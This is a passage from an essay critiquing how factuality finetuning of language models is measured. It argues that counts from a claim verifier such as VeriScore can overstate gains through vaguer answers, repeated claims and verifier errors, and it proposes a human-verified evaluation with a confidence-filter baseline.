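The number of supported claims can stay the same while answers become less informative. For *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two people rated the level of detail in 100 subjects' biographies written by a Mistral model trained for factuality, ignoring whether the details were true. The biographies still contained some details but were vaguer overall than the original model's. Repetition can also inflate the count. In one biography from the common test, VeriScore twice credited the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader.

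The verifier's false rejections also hide some loss of correct content. If a model stops making a true claim that the verifier used to reject, precision rises and the number of supported claims doesn't change. This could happen often, because many rejected claims lack evidence rather than being contradicted by it. Jafari and colleagues found that unsupported claims were more common than contradicted ones across the models they tested.

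If the error rates from the 300-claim check apply here, 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones really had support. Meta's composite reward would then have raised the number of supported claims per answer only from about 30.5 to 31.9, although VeriScore counted 5.5 more. The model still became far more accurate without losing correct content, but most of the apparent gain in detail would disappear.

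Binary RAR looks worse under the same assumption, because the number of claims with real support would have fallen from about 16 to 10 per biography. But Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2 used a different verifier, which may reject fewer true claims, and Qwen3-8B may have invented more claims than the models in the common test. Nobody has checked by hand how often the verifier was wrong about the claims that disappeared, so it is unknown whether their method selectively omits false claims.

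A better experiment would start with a list of facts the untrained model can produce. Researchers could sample dozens of its answers to each question, have people verify every distinct claim, and keep the true and relevant ones. The trained and untrained models would then answer the same questions at several requested lengths, and people would count how many of the listed facts each answer included. Researchers should also compare the trained model with a simpler method, which deletes the least confident claims from the untrained model's answers until precision is equal. If the trained model states more of the listed facts at that precision, training has achieved something that deletion can't. Otherwise, a confidence filter would work at least as well without any training.
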